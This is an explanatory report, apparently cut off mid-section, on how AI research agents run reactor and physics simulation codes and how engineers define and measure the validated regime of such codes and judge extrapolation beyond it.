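# Oversight of AI research agents that run validated simulation codes outside their tested regimes

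## Simulation codes, validation, and the agents that now run them

A simulation code is a program that calculates how a physical system behaves, using equations, numerical methods and fitted constants. Engineers use these programs to predict what happens when a reactor loses its coolant or a metal plate takes an impact, usually because the real experiment would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Many are legacy codes, which have been in use for many years and which people trust because of the tests they have accumulated. Those tests cover a limited range of conditions. Outside that range, a code will normally still run and produce results, but nobody has shown that the results are correct.

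Until recently, a human analyst set up each run, and part of the job was to consider whether the run fell within the regime where the code had been tested. Research agents are AI systems, usually built around a language model, that choose and carry out the steps of a study. They have now started to set up these runs.

### What a simulation code contains

The RELAP series of reactor codes serves as a running example. Idaho National Laboratory's *45th Anniversary of RELAP5* (2024) dates the series to 1966, when the code modelled a reactor's cooling system as three volumes of water. Work on RELAP5 began in 1979 with a 4,000-line pilot. The code now has 350,000 lines and more than 1,000 individual users, and companies use it in licence applications to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

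At the bottom of such a code are conservation equations, which are bookkeeping for mass, momentum and energy. RELAP5 divides the plant into a chain of volumes and keeps three balances for the liquid and three for the steam, so six equations in all. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, give a general form that fits most codes of this family. Slightly shortened, it is

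$$\frac{\partial A(U)}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot F(U,W) = Q(U,W), \qquad C(U,W;\theta)=0.$$

Here $U$ holds the main unknowns, such as pressure and temperature, and $W$ holds the quantities calculated from them. $A$ is what each volume stores, $F$ is what flows across its boundaries, and $Q$ is what sources add. The numerical method turns the left-hand equation into arithmetic by dividing space and time into small pieces. RELAP5 normally halves its time step and repeats the step when the error in the flow calculation gets too large.

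The right-hand equation, with its constants $\theta$, is where most of this report's trouble starts. It stands for the closure models: fitted formulas that take the place of physics the code does not resolve. RELAP5 needs them because it mostly treats a pipe as a line, with one average value across the pipe's width for each quantity. An NRC report on an earlier version, RELAP5/MOD2, traces how this averaging leaves terms in the equations that the equations themselves cannot supply. The heat passing from a fuel rod into boiling water, for instance, depends on bubbles far smaller than any volume in the model. RELAP5 gets it from a formula called the Chen correlation, which in outline reads

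$$h = F\,h_{\text{convection}} + S\,h_{\text{boiling}}.$$

The heat transfer coefficient $h$ is the sum of a term for flowing liquid and a term for bubble formation, and the factors $F$ and $S$ come from curves fitted to measurements. RELAP5 contains dozens of such formulas. It uses a "flow-regime map" to determine whether the steam is travelling as bubbles, slugs or a layer above the water, and switches formulas accordingly.

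Codes also need material data. The first RELAP looked up the properties of water in tables that covered pressures from 1 to 3,200 pounds per square inch. Each run also needs an input file, in which the user specifies the plant's geometry, materials, starting state and boundary conditions, as well as the solver settings.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers distinguish three activities that everyday speech would call "testing the model". Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly. Calibration means adjusting its constants so that the output fits data. Validation means checking its predictions against measurements for a stated quantity and range of conditions.

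A steel ball cooling in a room shows the difference. Suppose a very small code computes the ball's temperature $T$ from

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_{\text{room}}).$$

This equation has an exact solution, so verification doesn't require measuring a real ball. With $k = 0.02$ per minute, a room at 20 °C and a ball that starts at 80 °C, the exact temperature after 30 minutes is 52.9 °C. The simplest numerical method gives 50.7 °C with ten-minute steps and 51.9 °C with five-minute steps. The error roughly halves when the step halves, as theory predicts for this method, so the code is probably correct.

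Somebody calibrated the code by measuring a real ball's temperature as it cooled once and choosing the value of $k$ that matched, 0.02. To validate the code, they must now keep $k$ fixed, predict how a ball cools from, say, 65 °C, and compare the prediction with a new set of readings. If the two agree, there is some reason to trust the code for similar balls in still air below about 80 °C.

If the ball starts at 800 °C, the code runs exactly as before and its verification still holds. But hot objects lose heat by radiation, which increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Between 80 °C and 800 °C, the net heat the ball radiates to the room grows about 160-fold, while the total loss in the formula grows only 13-fold. The constant $k$ was a closure model that implicitly included a little radiation at low temperature. The code will predict that the ball stays hot far too long,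 and it will give no error message.

Validation also applies only to the particular output tested. The output on which a decision depends is called the quantity of interest. Good predictions of the ball's average temperature don't show that a code can predict the temperature difference between its centre and its surface, which is what matters to someone worried about cracking. In a reactor, a code may predict the pressure in the loop well but the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding badly. A code's tested regime, called the "validation domain" in the engineering literature, is the set of conditions over which people have validated it for a given quantity of interest.

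### Why people trust old codes, and where the trust runs out

There are good reasons to trust RELAP5. According to Idaho National Laboratory, users around the world have run the code billions of times, the developers have fixed the problems described in more than two thousand resulting trouble reports, and the test suites have grown with every release. The code also has a long record of comparison with experiments. According to Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *RELAP5/MOD3 Code Manual* (1995), the developers drew on test programmes such as LOFT and Semiscale, and tested the code on problems ranging from single phenomena to whole systems. For the model of steam and water rushing out of a break, the manual compares calculated flow rates with measurements from Marviken, a large test vessel in Sweden.

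Some of this evidence applies more widely than the rest. A corrected programming error stays corrected whatever the user simulates next. A match with Marviken data supports the break-flow model for water and steam leaving nozzles of roughly that size at roughly those pressures, but is almost no evidence about molten salt in a heat exchanger. Validation therefore justifies trusting a code only near the tested conditions, even though the code has a single reputation for all its uses.

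Successful codes often get used on systems they were not designed for. The developers of RELAP5 designed it for large pipe breaks in pressurised water reactors. Idaho National Laboratory now lists uses that include gas-cooled, liquid-metal and molten-salt reactors, as well as rocket engine coolant, and the code's 31 standard fluids include human blood. This wider use is legitimate. The developers added fluids and models over time, and the laboratory's *RELAP5-3D Reactor Analysis Software* cites international benchmarks and analyses that the NRC has accepted. But only some of the four decades of work on water reactors applies to a molten-salt design, and someone needs to know which parts do.

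Much of that knowledge is outside the program, and an input file need not contain any of it. One volume of the 1995 manual covers models and correlations, with the stated purpose of letting users judge whether the code suits their application. Its entry on the Chen correlation lists the conditions Chen tested, with one table for water and another for other fluids. A separate volume collects guidelines developed over years of use. Experienced analysts also remember details that aren't in the manuals, such as which option works poorly at low flow or which old comparison looked better than it should have.

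### What a research agent does with a code

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the lowest pump speed that keeps a sodium cooling loop below some temperature. The agent works out what the request leaves unsaid, which is usually a lot. It searches the simulation code's documentation and any design reports, writes an input file and submits the job. When the job ends, it reads the output. If the run crashed, the agent looks at the error message, edits the file and resubmits. If the run finished, the agent compares the temperature with the target, picks a new pump speed and runs the code again. At some point it stops and writes up an answer.

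In May 2025, chatbots still could not write working input files for some important simulation codes. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where fourteen teams tried the chatbots of the time on nuclear problems. The teams working with SCALE, MCNP and other restricted codes could not get an input file that worked, despite a great deal of prompting.

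A year later, *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) presented a working agent of the same name that writes input files for SAM, Argonne National Laboratory's code for advanced reactors. Writing these files can take an analyst days to weeks per model. SAM is similarly closed-source, so little of it appears in language models' training data, and the developers gave the agent the user guide and theory manual to search. The agent also has tools for reading PDFs, drawings and spreadsheets. It first puts what it finds into an intermediate file, with sources and assumptions marked, so that a person can correct it before the agent writes the SAM input.

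The developers tried the agent on four cases, from a single sodium pipe to the primary loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment. It used all 79 values supplied in spreadsheets, recovered all 37 attributes it needed from images, and found 45 of the 51 items it needed in PDF text. All four models ran. In one case, when a user worried about a high system pressure, the agent traced it to a wrong loss coefficient and fixed the file.

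In the published work, however, a person still ran SAM and analysed the results by hand, though the developers write that they have since been automating those steps. They judged the results by whether the salt heated up in the core and cooled in the heat exchanger, and whether pressure fell along the pipe, as expected. This is a sensible check on an input file, but it doesn't compare the results with measurements, and a model well outside SAM's tested regime could pass it.

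Lie and colleagues built JutulGPT on JutulDarcy, a simulator of flow through porous rock. The agent runs the code itself, reads the solver's diagnostics and revises until a run completes. They also describe MooseAgent, which does something similar for MOOSE, a framework for coupled physics problems. They call JutulGPT's cycle "interpret, act, validate" and treat a completed run as a certificate of validity, on the grounds that JutulDarcy will not finish unless its conservation errors are below tolerance and its solver has converged.

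That certificate is useful, but in the terms used above it counts as verification. It shows that the run solved the chosen equations to the required accuracy. Measurements are needed to show whether those equations, with those constants, describe the rock in question, and the cooling-ball code would earn the same certificate at 800 °C. The AutoSAM paper also uses the word "validated", for input files that pass checks of syntax and basic physics. A reader from reactor safety could easily think either phrase claims much more than it does.

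Lie and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in JutulGPT's log. The agent records the assumptions it makes when a request is vague, but not the defaults the simulator fills in when the agent leaves a setting unspecified. A reviewer would want to know that a closure model had been chosen by default.

Agents also still make simpler mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) had eight language models write input files for LAMMPS, a widely used code that simulates the motion of individual atoms. Each model made ten attempts at each of three tasks. On the hardest task, a simulated impact in niobium, only one of the 80 scripts was fully correct. Two models did better when they could call an automatic checker, producing five correct scripts out of six across the three tasks. The models dated from August 2024 to April 2026, so current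 ones may well do better.

One of the easier tasks was to heat a nickel crystal from 300 K to 2,500 K, past its melting point. The forces between the atoms come from a fitted formula, this field's equivalent of a closure model. Holbrook and colleagues checked whether each script's crystal spacing, temperatures, time step and heating rate matched the request. A script could pass all these checks with a force formula that nobody had tested on liquid nickel. The researchers note that a simulation can run to completion and still be inaccurate.

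### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy leads the largest effort to make this routine, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) puts the whole effort at $5 billion, with several federal agencies contributing.

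The research awards are a smaller part of that. A Department of Energy briefing from March 2026 describes a $293 million funding call, with $500,000 to $750,000 for nine-month trials and $6 million to $15 million for three-year projects. The department's July announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), lists 278 projects across 342 institutions, the largest of which is a $60 million nuclear energy project. The teams get access to AI agent frameworks and to the national laboratories' supercomputers. By October the first-year total was 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which also announced $159 million for twelve of the larger projects. Many of the projects don't involve agents running simulation codes (one is expanding a database of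 RNA structures). Others are more closely related, such as a multi-agent system for managing underground geothermal reservoirs.

The plans are more explicit than the award lists. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) quotes one challenge, on nuclear safety work, that calls for AI "autonomously configuring and running large simulation campaigns", alongside test harnesses for the AI's outputs and audit logs. Another calls for reactor schedules at least twice as fast, with humans in the loop. A workflow diagram in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's slide deck *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* includes a "Sim Setup Agent" and the simulation code. The deck also lists a programme topic on translating legacy Fortran and C++ codes into modern form, so the old codes are going to stay in service,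 with agents as new users.

Those users will be working under a rule that Dick Wagner, the original architect of RELAP5, set for the code in 1979: "If it gets through input processing, it should run the entire transient." The rule suited engineers who paid for every minute of computer time, but it also means that a completed run is weak evidence that the physics still holds. A run that finishes without an error message and gives a wrong result is a silent failure. An analyst who spent two weeks building one model had some chance of sensing such a failure, but an agent may build hundreds of models in that time. If the code rarely stops when it leaves its tested regime, it is unclear who or what will notice.

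## The tested regime and how its edge is measured

Every validation experiment compares the code's output with measurements at a single point, defined by one geometry, one set of materials, one starting state and one set of boundary conditions. A tested regime is a region that people draw around such points, so they have to decide how far from each point the result still applies.

To make the definition exact, let $x$ be the full list of conditions, $q$ the quantity of interest, and $\varepsilon$ the largest error the user can accept. Experimenters have run tests at $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The code passes test $i$ if

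$$|q_{\text{code}}(x_i) - q_{\text{measured}}(x_i)| + u_i \le \varepsilon,$$

where $u_i$ is the uncertainty of the measurement. The tested regime for $q$ at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is the set of conditions close enough to passed tests that the code's error there should be about the same. The test results are facts, but "close enough" is an inference. A change in $q$ or $\varepsilon$ changes the regime, even if the code and the data stay the same.

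Engineers usually leave $\varepsilon$ out. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview published by NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, the validation specialist William Oberkampf insists that validation means only assessing accuracy. By that definition, a code can be validated at a condition where it is 40% wrong. The convention is sensible, but someone who hears that a run was "inside the validation domain" will probably assume the answer was accurate.

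Oberkampf also warns against assuming that accuracy is constant inside the domain, because a model's approximations hold better in some places than in others. The interviewer, Gregory Westwater, recalls sets of tests where eight conditions agreed within 5% and a ninth was off by 15%, until repeat measurements resolved the discrepancy. Until then, the tested regime had a gap at that condition for a user who needed agreement within 10%. Oberkampf suggests, if there is time, fitting a surface to the errors found in the tests and using it to estimate the error at any point between them.

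### Other ranges that look similar

The cooling-ball code has several ranges that are easy to confuse with its tested regime. The program accepts any number as a starting temperature, including −400 °C, which is below absolute zero. Its numerical method is stable for any time step under 100 minutes, because each step multiplies the temperature gap between ball and room by $1 - k\,\Delta t$, and with $k = 0.02$ per minute the size of that factor exceeds 1 only when $\Delta t$ exceeds 100 minutes. This condition doesn't depend on temperature, so a run from 800 °C is as stable as a run from 65 °C.

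The calibrated range goes up to 80 °C, the ball's starting temperature when $k$ was measured. Strictly, the validated range goes up to only 65 °C, the starting temperature in the one comparison that used readings not used to measure $k$.

The calibrated range is the hardest of these to tell from the tested regime because both are based on real measurements. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an international exercise called PREMIUM, in which participants from sixteen institutions used German experiments on re-flooding a hot reactor core with water to estimate the uncertainty in their codes' closure models. They then tried to predict French experiments without seeing the results. The uncertainty estimates varied widely between codes and methods, and Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the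 lack of an agreed procedure. Given this much disagreement about the models' errors, a good fit to one experiment is weak evidence that a code will predict another.

The quantity being compared can also change from one stage to the next. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) recommends that modellers write down four separate domains, and illustrates them with a model of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier. Modellers verify the code on simple problems with known solutions. They calibrate it on the glacier's surface velocity, and validate it on how fast the line where the ice begins to float has moved over the last decade. Then they use it to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. Each stage has less data than the one before, and nobody can check the forecast.

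### Boxes, hulls and distances

The simplest way to draw an edge is to give each input a lower and an upper limit, which makes a box. The tables of Chen's test conditions in the RELAP5 manual give limits of this kind, as did the limits table for Crater, the program engineers used to assess the foam strike on the space shuttle *Columbia*. A box is easy to write down and check, but it includes every combination of values inside the limits, even when no one has tested anything similar.

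A tighter edge is the convex hull of the tests, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. A condition $x$ lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of test conditions:

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The hull excludes the box's empty corners but still includes any empty space in the middle, and one unusual experiment can stretch it a long way.

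A third approach measures how far a condition is from the centre of the tests, allowing for the way inputs varied together. This is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the test conditions and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records the spread of each input and the correlations between them.

Suppose a code for water loops has two inputs, temperature and pressure, and experimenters ran the hotter tests at higher pressure to keep the water liquid. Measure both inputs in standard deviations from their averages, and let their correlation across the tests be 0.9. The tests span −2 to 2 on each input. An agent proposes two new runs, one at (1.5, 1.5) and one at (1.5, −1.5). Both pass the box. For two inputs in these units, the formula becomes

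$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2(0.9)\,x_1x_2}{1-0.9^2}.$$

At (1.5, 1.5), $D^2 = (4.5 - 4.05)/0.19 = 2.37$, so $D$ is about 1.5. At (1.5, −1.5), $D^2 = (4.5 + 4.05)/0.19 = 45$, so $D$ is about 6.7. If the tests followed a bell-shaped distribution, about 31% of them would have a larger $D$ than the first point, and only about one in six billion would have a larger $D$ than the second.

The physics is consistent with the arithmetic. Pressurised reactors normally run with hot water at high pressure, but equally hot water at low pressure may boil. At 300 °C, for instance, water is liquid at 150 bar and steam at 60 bar. The box does not distinguish between the two runs because it has separate limits for temperature and pressure.

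Mahalanobis distance can also mislead, because it treats the tests as one cluster. If half are at low flow and half at high flow, the point midway between the two groups has a distance of zero, though nobody has tested anything near it. Distance to the nearest test avoids that problem. *Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric*, by Atamturktur, Egeberg and colleagues, starts from the same concern, that good results at separate tested settings don't guarantee good results across the whole domain unless the experiments have explored it sufficiently.

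All these measures get worse as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a code has 50 independent, normally distributed inputs and a record of 100 tests. A new condition drawn from the same distribution will typically be about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ standard deviations from the centre, because the deviations in all 50 inputs contribute to the distance. The furthest of the 100 tests in that direction will usually reach only about 2.5. The new point is therefore outside the hull, even though it is typical of the distribution. Experimenters would need about a trillion tests for one to be likely to reach as far in that direction.

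The box does only slightly better. With 100 tests and two independent inputs, a new condition from the same distribution falls inside the box of tested values about 96% of the time, but with 50 inputs that drops to 37%. The threshold for Mahalanobis distance must rise with the number of inputs, since a limit of 3 would reject almost everything in this example. Computing the distance also requires more tests than inputs, because otherwise $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

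A rule that rejects nearly every run isn't much use, and people will learn to ignore it. In the NAFEMS interview, Oberkampf says that even if you are outside the validation domain but still "relatively close", you have to ask what close means in a space with many dimensions. The best answer I know of in the engineering literature is to work out which inputs matter to the quantity of interest, instead of counting them all equally.

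### Dimensionless groups

Fluid engineers have long cut down the number of inputs by combining them. Whether flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent depends on speed $V$, pipe diameter $L$, density $\rho$ and viscosity $\mu$, but only through one combination, the Reynolds number:

$$Re = \frac{\rho V L}{\mu}.$$

The Reynolds number measures a fluid's inertia relative to the viscous forces that damp disturbances. Its units cancel, so its value is the same in any system of measurement. Two flows with the same Reynolds number behave alike in pipes of the same shape and relative roughness, even if one fluid is water and the other is liquid metal.

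A tested regime defined by Reynolds number can therefore include fluids and temperatures that were never tested. Sodium at 400 °C flowing at 1 metre per second through a 5 cm pipe has a Reynolds number of about 150,000. Water at room temperature reaches the same value in the same pipe at about 3 metres per second, so a cheap water experiment can validate a code's pressure drop for the sodium loop. A regime defined by temperature and fluid type would have excluded the sodium run.

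Heat transfer also depends on the Prandtl number, the ratio of how fast momentum spreads through a fluid to how fast heat does. It is about 7 for the water but only 0.005 for the sodium, because liquid metal conducts heat so well. The sodium run is therefore inside the regime tested by the water experiment for pressure drop, but far outside it for wall temperature.

The method depends on having the right list of groups. For the cooling ball, the run at 800 °C would stand out only if the engineer had thought to include the ratio of radiated heat to heat carried off by the air, because no other group on the list would account for radiation.

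### Similarity in nuclear criticality safety

The most developed way to decide which inputs matter comes from nuclear criticality safety, which aims to prevent stored or transported nuclear fuel from starting a chain reaction. A chain reaction dies out if $k_{\text{eff}}$, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before, is below 1. Analysts calculate $k_{\text{eff}}$ for a system such as a shipping package and validate their code against benchmarks, which are well-documented experiments where people assembled fuel until it was just critical. An international handbook contains more than 5,000 of these configurations.

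Analysts traditionally defined the "area of applicability" by limits on a few parameters, such as the fuel's enrichment and the ratio of hydrogen to fissile atoms. *Reassessing the Origins and Contemporary Relevance of ck Acceptability Parameters* (2025), a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes that valid ranges for such parameters remain hard to establish. The laboratory's TSUNAMI software uses a different method, which Marshall, Greene and colleagues at Oak Ridge describe in the NRC's *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation* (2025).

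They start from the observation that modern neutron codes get most of their error from nuclear data, the measured probabilities that a neutron will scatter, cause fission or be absorbed. For each of these data, TSUNAMI calculates a sensitivity, the percentage change in $k_{\text{eff}}$ caused by a 1% change in the datum. Call the list of sensitivities $S$, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the data's relative uncertainties. The resulting relative variance in $k_{\text{eff}}$ is

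$$\sigma^2 = S\,C\,S^{T}.$$

For an application $a$ and a benchmark $b$, the similarity coefficient is

$$c_k = \frac{S_a\,C\,S_b^{T}}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}.$$

The similarity between two systems can be measured with a correlation coefficient. It is close to 1 when both systems depend on the same uncertain data in the same proportions, in which case errors in those data should push both calculations off by similar amounts. A package and an experiment can have a high coefficient even if they look nothing alike.

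Decent evidence supports the premise that the stated uncertainties bound the errors. In a comparison with 140 benchmarks of low-enriched uranium rods in water, every calculated value lay within one standard deviation of the expected one. The average error was far smaller than the uncertainty in the data would have allowed.

The usual guidance treats benchmarks with $c_k$ of at least 0.9 as highly similar and those between 0.8 and 0.9 as marginally similar. These cut-offs have little support. They seem to come from studies where the estimated error began to behave differently once less similar benchmarks were included. This change occurred at a $c_k$ between 0.8 and 0.9 that varied from system to system. NRC staff once recommended stricter labels, partly because people had little experience with the software in 2006. More recent work has not produced a threshold that applies generally.

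The uncertainty data also matter a great deal. The NRC report works through a package holding two fuel assemblies, alone and in square arrays of increasing size. The analysts compared it with 2,104 benchmarks, using two successive editions of the US nuclear data library, and counted those with $c_k$ of at least 0.9:

| Packages in the model | ENDF/B-VII.1 data | ENDF/B-VIII.0 data |
| --- | --- | --- |
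| 1 | 641 | 1,008 |
| 100 | 175 | 826 |
| Infinite array | 11 | 331 |

The middle column shows the method working as it should. Neutrons that leak out of a lone package are lost, but in a large array they enter the next one, so data about leakage matter less and absorption in the steel walls matters more. Eight of the eleven surviving benchmarks come from a series designed to represent fuel in a storage rack or transport package, with steel walls between the assemblies. Someone choosing benchmarks by a few limits on enrichment and hydrogen content could easily have missed that similarity.

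Across the bottom row, the number of highly similar experiments rises thirtyfold, even though the package and the experiments are the same and the calculated sensitivities barely differ. The rise comes from a different estimate of how uncertain the nuclear data are. The newer library's developers warn that its covariances overstate the uncertainty in $k_{\text{eff}}$, so the count of 331 similar benchmarks depends partly on physics and partly on disputed uncertainty estimates.

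A high score can also hide a missing ingredient. Suppose two unrelated data contribute uncertainties of 0.4% and 0.2% to an application, and a benchmark shares the first contribution but doesn't involve the second at all. Then

$$c_k = \frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2+0.2^2}\times 0.4} = 0.89,$$

just short of "highly similar".

The same report has a similar case, a drum of fuel pebbles in which graphite and water are the two main materials that slow the neutrons down. TSUNAMI found 131 benchmarks with $c_k$ of at least 0.8, but none contained a significant amount of graphite. The library lists small uncertainties for graphite's data, so they contribute only 0.029% to a total uncertainty of 0.677% and hardly affect $c_k$. The lack of graphite in the benchmarks is fine if the library is right about graphite, but $c_k$ can't show whether it is. The analysts list graphite as a gap in the validation.

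### Drifting states and unmeasured quantities

All these measures need a list of conditions to work on, and the input file, though the obvious choice, isn't enough. Suppose an agent simulates a sodium loop with a tested pump speed, heater power and inlet temperature, but simulates an hour of operation when the experiments lasted ten minutes. Sodium in a side branch keeps warming and reaches 750 °C by minute forty, while the heat-transfer formula for that branch has data only up to 600 °C. The agent's other inputs were all within their limits, but nobody had thought to set a limit on duration.

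*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) separates a model's conservation laws from its closure models, and requires that each closure model be used only within the range where it was calibrated and tested. That range is often defined by local conditions, such as the temperature in one volume at one moment. A run with 200 volumes and 100,000 time steps can therefore use a closure model under 20 million sets of conditions, any of which might fall outside the range. The tested regime has to cover these computed states as well as the inputs.

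Checking computed states can miss a problem, because the same code produces them. If the heat-transfer formula gives temperatures that are too low, the calculated sodium may stay below 600 °C when the sodium in a real loop would not. A state outside the limits is a good reason to distrust a run, but states inside them are weaker evidence that the run is sound.

Changing the quantity of interest causes a different problem. Suppose tests show that a code predicts temperatures in a steel plate to within 5 °C, and an engineer then uses it to calculate stress. Like cracking in the steel ball, stress depends on a temperature difference, in this case between the plate's two faces. If the code gives 320 °C and 300 °C, the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 30 °C, and the stress could be off by half. The stress could also be nearly exact, if both temperatures are too high or too low by the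 same amount. The engineer can't tell which from the temperature tests alone. Under the definition above, stress has its own tested regime, which is empty here because the code's stress predictions haven't been tested.

A common statistical approach is to fit a correction to the gap between calculated and measured temperatures. Oliver and colleagues point out that such a correction generally can't be applied directly to a quantity that wasn't observed, such as the stress. They instead put the error term inside the closure model, so that it affects both the temperature and the stress. This represents the uncertainty in the stress prediction more accurately, but it requires knowing which formula is at fault.

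### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists face a similar problem with models that predict a compound's properties, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires such a model to have a defined "applicability domain" before regulators can treat it as valid. The guidance doesn't prescribe a single method for defining this domain, and chemists use boxes, hulls and distances much like those above.

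A popular choice is leverage, which measures how strongly a point at some position would pull on a fitted regression. For a regression on $n$ compounds it is simply the Mahalanobis distance in another form:

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{D^2}{n-1}.$$

A common rule of thumb flags a compound when $h$ exceeds $3(p+1)/n$, where $p$ is the number of molecular properties in the model. With two properties and 100 compounds, the limit is a distance of about 2.8. This limit would pass the water-loop run at (1.5, 1.5) in the earlier example but flag the one at (1.5, −1.5).

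The chemists' domain usually describes the data used to fit the model, so it is closer to a calibrated range than to a tested regime. That makes sense for a purely statistical model, which has little to rely on outside the range of its data. A simulation code also has conservation laws, which still hold outside the tested regime. Simulation could usefully borrow the obligation to state the domain along with the model.

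### Where new physics begins

Geometric measures describe where the tests are but can't show whether the physics changes just beyond them. How far a run goes beyond the tests is a poor guide to whether the physics has changed.

Doubling the highest tested value can produce a large error or a small one, as friction in a smooth pipe shows. For slow flow, the friction factor is $64/Re$, and tests at Reynolds numbers ($Re$) from 500 to 2,000 will agree with this formula almost perfectly. At 4,000, twice the highest tested value, the formula gives 0.016. This is about 60% below the real friction factor of about 0.040, because the flow has usually become turbulent by then. For turbulent flow, one formula is $0.316/Re^{1/4}$. If it has been tested from 10,000 to 50,000, then at 100,000, again twice the highest tested value, it gives 0.0178, which is only about 1% below the true figure of about 0.0180.

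The slow-flow tests give no sign of this. A thousand more tests below 2,000 would increase confidence in the formula without making it any more accurate at 4,000. Staying inside the hull doesn't guarantee safety either. If there are tests at 1,000 and 10,000 but none in between, the transition to turbulence lies within the tested range.

The National Academies list both the degree of extrapolation and the level of empiricism in the model among the factors that affect validation. The pipe example shows why distance from the tested regime isn't enough to judge the risk. Someone can tell that a Reynolds number of 4,000 is dangerous and 100,000 is not only if they know about turbulence, either from theory or from experiments that aren't in the code's test record.

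## When running a code beyond its tests is justified

An engineer defending a result from outside a code's tested regime will probably point to the code's record. The code did well in its validation tests, so we can trust its result here too. In full, that argument has three premises:

1. The code solves its equations correctly.
2. In the tests, the code predicted the quantity of interest to within an acceptable error.
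3. The code's error under the new conditions is about the same as its error in the tests.

If all three are true, the new result is accurate enough to use. Verification supports the claim about the equations, and most of that support still holds when conditions change. For example, the cooling-ball code solves its equation as well at 800 °C as at 80 °C. The claim about the tests describes past results, so new runs don't affect it. Inside the tested regime, nearby passed tests support the remaining claim, that errors carry over from the old conditions to the new ones. That support is missing outside the regime, more or less by definition.

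An unsupported claim may still be true. One of the two pipe-friction formulas stayed accurate well beyond its tests, and the other didn't. But their records were equally good, so an engineer couldn't tell from the records which formula to trust.

This gap is easy to miss in the short version of the argument, because "validated" sounds like a permanent property of the code. Oliver and colleagues refuse to call a model valid in general, and they note that a false model can still give valid predictions. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but engineers use it routinely because its errors don't affect the answers they need.

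### Prediction is often the purpose

Banning all runs outside the tested regime would remove much of the reason for having simulation codes. Oliver and colleagues point out that people predict a quantity because they have no observations of it. For example, nobody would cut the main coolant pipe of a working power station to check the cladding temperature that RELAP5 predicts.

Banning the use of a code beyond its tests wouldn't stop people extrapolating. Somebody would still have to decide whether a reactor is safe, and without the code they would fall back on judgement. That judgement comes from much the same experience as the code's test record, but unlike the code, it isn't constrained to conserve mass and energy.

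The practical case for extrapolating is strong, but needing a number is no evidence that the number is right. The claim that the errors measured in testing also apply outside the tested regime has to be supported by something other than the test record.

### Reliable theory with less reliable parts

Oliver and colleagues find that support in the structure of physical models. They write the trusted theory, such as the conservation laws, as

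$$\mathcal{R}(u,\tau;r)=0.$$

Here $u$ is the state of the system and $r$ is the scenario, which includes the geometry and the loads. The theory also needs a quantity $\tau$, such as a friction force, that it cannot supply itself. An embedded model, which is their more general term for a closure model, fills the gap:

$$\tau \approx \tau_m(u;s,\theta)+\epsilon_m.$$

The constants $\theta$ come from calibration, and $\epsilon_m$ represents the embedded model's error. Extrapolation is possible because the conditions that matter to the embedded model, $s$, can differ from the scenario $r$.

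In their example, the scenario includes a building's structure and the loads on it, and there may never have been a building like it. But the formula for how steel stretches depends only on local conditions, such as strain and temperature. If the steel in the new building never strains further than steel has in laboratory tests, an engineer can predict how the building will behave by extrapolating only the trusted theory and using the steel formula within its tested range.

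Running a code beyond its tests is justified only if each embedded model stays within its tested range and the theory it is embedded in is beyond doubt in the new scenario. All the available measurements, including those used for calibration, must also be plausible under the whole model with its stated uncertainties.

The last requirement is that the quantity of interest must not depend strongly on any feature of an embedded model that the data have not tested. If a prediction depends strongly on a reaction rate that no experiment has constrained, it is only as reliable as the initial guess at that rate. Dependence on the speed of light is acceptable because its value is reliable without any new test.

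These conditions are hard to check in a reactor code. Wu and colleagues explain that developers first test many closure models against experiments that isolate one phenomenon. Once a closure model is used in a system code under other conditions, the user no longer knows how accurate it is. Some phenomena can't be isolated in experiments, so analysts have to assess several closure models together. Errors in two models could then cancel in the experiment but add up elsewhere.

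For this reason, Oliver and colleagues recommend a pyramid of evidence, with many cheap tests of single formulas at the base and a few expensive tests of systems close to the real one at the top. A formula can pass every test at the base while omitting an effect that appears only in a complete system. They concede that their procedure may not reveal that a phenomenon is missing if nobody has recognised it and it doesn't affect the measured quantities.

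### A spring, a mass and a warm damper

The same researchers try out their procedure on a mass attached to a spring and a damper. The trusted theory is Newton's second law. The embedded models say that the spring's force is proportional to displacement and the damper's force is proportional to speed, which gives

$$m\ddot{x}+c\dot{x}+kx=0.$$

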